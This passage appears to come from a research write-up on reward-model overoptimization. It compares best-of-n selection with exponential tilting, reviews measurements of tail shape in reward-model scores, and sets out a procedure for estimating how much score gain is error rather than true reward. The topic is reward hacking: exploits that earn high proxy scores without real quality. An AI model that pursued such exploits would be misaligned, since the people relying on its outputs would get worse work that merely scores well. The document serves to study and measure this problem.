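The conclusion holds for best-of-n and exponential tilting if average true reward has a single peak across score percentiles, as in the example with u¹²(1 − u). Real reward models probably don't oscillate endlessly, but two kinds of exploit at different score levels could produce two peaks. HedgeTune, the paper's method for choosing the selection strength, searches for a point where true reward stops changing. If there are several such points, it could return a minor peak or even a low point. Checking the whole curve of true reward against selection strength is safer and requires no extra data.

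### Do reward-model scores have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested this in 2024 on two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They used each model to score 30,000 strings of 1,024 random tokens. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens written by Llama 2 7B-chat, whose outputs are closer to those of a real base policy than random tokens are.

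One of their tools was the Hill estimator, which takes the k highest values, divides each by the k-th highest, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. This is repeated for many choices of k. The estimate settles near 0.5 for a power law where scores exceed x with probability 1/x², but it doesn't settle at a positive level for a light tail.

Starling's scores on the Llama texts looked roughly normal, with a longer tail on the low side, and the Hill estimate didn't settle on a value. Pythia's scores on random tokens also looked normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. The Hill estimate was about 0.20 over part of the range, which would imply a 1/x⁵ law, but it fluctuated elsewhere, and one outlier could indicate a heavy tail.

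Random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so the researchers also searched directly for token strings that Starling would score highly. The best one scored about 2.2, but Llama would write it with a probability of only around e⁻¹³⁴⁰. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average score by less than 0.03. A threshold with the same divergence would keep only the top 1 in about 630,000 outputs and raise the average score far more. The string is therefore very different from the exploits that heavy tails would allow, which give extreme rewards for little KL divergence. However, the search covered only a tiny fraction of the possible strings.

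More recent evidence is consistent with this. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) shows 5,000 scores from the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 for each of two partial solutions to a competition maths problem. The bulk of each distribution was often skewed, but the upper tail closely followed a truncated normal. Aouad and colleagues plot the gold scores of all 8,192 responses to four of their prompts, and for each prompt the longer tail was on the low side.

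These measurements are of scores, not errors. Kwa and colleagues argue that a light-tailed score strongly suggests a light-tailed error, because an equally heavy-tailed true reward would have to cancel out a heavy-tailed error. That seems right for the range the samples cover, but an exploit that occurs once in 100,000 outputs has about an 85% chance of being absent from a sample of 16,000.

Estimates of tail shape are also uncertain. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) proposes a protocol for catching false positives. It describes a common method that fits a shape parameter ξ to the values above a high cut-off. A positive ξ means a power-law-like tail, zero means an exponential-like tail, and a negative ξ means the values have a hard maximum. The standard error is about (1 + ξ)/√n for n values above the cut-off, so with 100 values and a true ξ of 0, sampling error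 alone can easily produce estimates between −0.2 and 0.2. Lowering the cut-off raises n but brings in ordinary values that don't belong to the tail. Hsu and colleagues face the same trade-off when they estimate tails for each prompt.

A more basic problem is that the normal, exponential and lognormal distributions all have ξ = 0, so even a perfect estimate of ξ wouldn't distinguish them. The tilt exists at every strength for the normal but at none for the lognormal.

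Light tails wouldn't settle the comparison. Yano and colleagues show that when correct and wrong answers both have normally distributed scores, best-of-n can favor wrong answers despite their lower average score if their scores vary enough. For example, suppose half of all answers are correct. Correct answers' scores have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and wrong answers' scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5. Keeping the top 23% lowers the share of wrong answers from 50% to 34%, but keeping only the top 2.3% brings it back to 50%. Exponential tilting with the same divergence as the stricter threshold, 3.8 nats, raises it to 64%.

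### Measuring the error share from a pool of responses

A developer with a pool of responses and two scores for each can measure the error share directly, without estimating any tail. For a prompt with N responses, proxy scores r and gold scores v, the procedure is:

1. Choose a kept fraction q and give equal weight to the qN responses with the highest proxy scores. If responses tie at the cut-off, divide the remaining weight equally among them.
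2. Give every response a weight proportional to exp(βr), scaled so that the weights sum to one. Calculate the KL divergence as the sum of weight × log(N × weight), and adjust β, for example by bisection, until this equals the threshold's log(1/q).
3. Average r and v under each set of weights and subtract the plain averages over the pool. This gives each scheme's gain in score and gain in true reward.
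4. Average the gains over prompts. The error share is 1 minus the gain in true reward divided by the gain in score.

It is important to average over prompts before dividing, because a prompt where the score barely rises can have an enormous ratio. Repeating the calculation on random resamples of the prompts gives an interval for the difference between the schemes. To imitate RLHF more closely, we could use one β for all prompts and match the average divergence instead.

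The proxy and gold scores need a common unit. We could reasonably give both the same standard deviation, or follow Gao and colleagues and rescale the proxy so that its score differences best predict the gold model's preferences. The choice changes the size of the error share but not which scheme has the larger one. For example, doubling all proxy scores halves the matching β, leaves the tilted weights unchanged, and halves the ratio of true reward to proxy score for both schemes. In any unit, a share is above 100% exactly when true reward falls.

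The pools of Aouad and colleagues and of Khalaf and colleagues are suitable for this calculation. With 8,192 responses per prompt, a threshold at the top 1% keeps 82. The divergence on a pool can't exceed the natural log of the number of responses, which is 9.0 nats for 8,192 responses and 9.4 for 12,600, and tied scores lower this limit. In some of the human-rated data that Choi and colleagues used, 85–89% of items shared the top score, so no selection method that treats tied items alike could exceed about 0.16 nats.

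The tilt runs short of data long before that limit. Choi and colleagues measure how many responses effectively contribute to a weighted average as one over the sum of the squared weights. For a threshold, this is the number of responses kept, N · exp(−KL). For a tilt on normally distributed scores, it is about N · exp(−2 · KL). At a KL of 2.3 nats, a pool of 8,192 gives the threshold about 820 effective responses and the tilt about 82. At 4.6 nats, the threshold still has about 82, but the formula gives less than one for the tilt, so the pool no longer represents the true tilt. A comparison at that strength would probably understate how much the tilt is affected by reward-model errors among the highest scores, and averaging over more prompts wouldn't fix this.

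Rare exploits cause the same problem at any strength. If one response in a million is an exploit, fewer than 1% of the pools contain one, but tilting the real base policy might make it common. Adding responses from a model already trained against the proxy would help find such exploits. Each added response needs a weight equal to its probability under the base policy divided by its probability under the mixture that produced the pool. For long texts, these weights can vary so much that a few responses dominate the estimate.

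A gold reward model only approximates true reward. If both models overrate long or confident answers, their shared error counts as true reward, and the measured error share is too low whenever selection favours such answers. Gao and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap between what labellers choose and what people want. Having people rate a random sample of the responses each scheme selects, along with some from the base policy, would reveal much of the shared error. Random mistakes by the raters would widen the interval without favouring either scheme, but if the raters also overrate confident answers, their ratings would not reveal that error.
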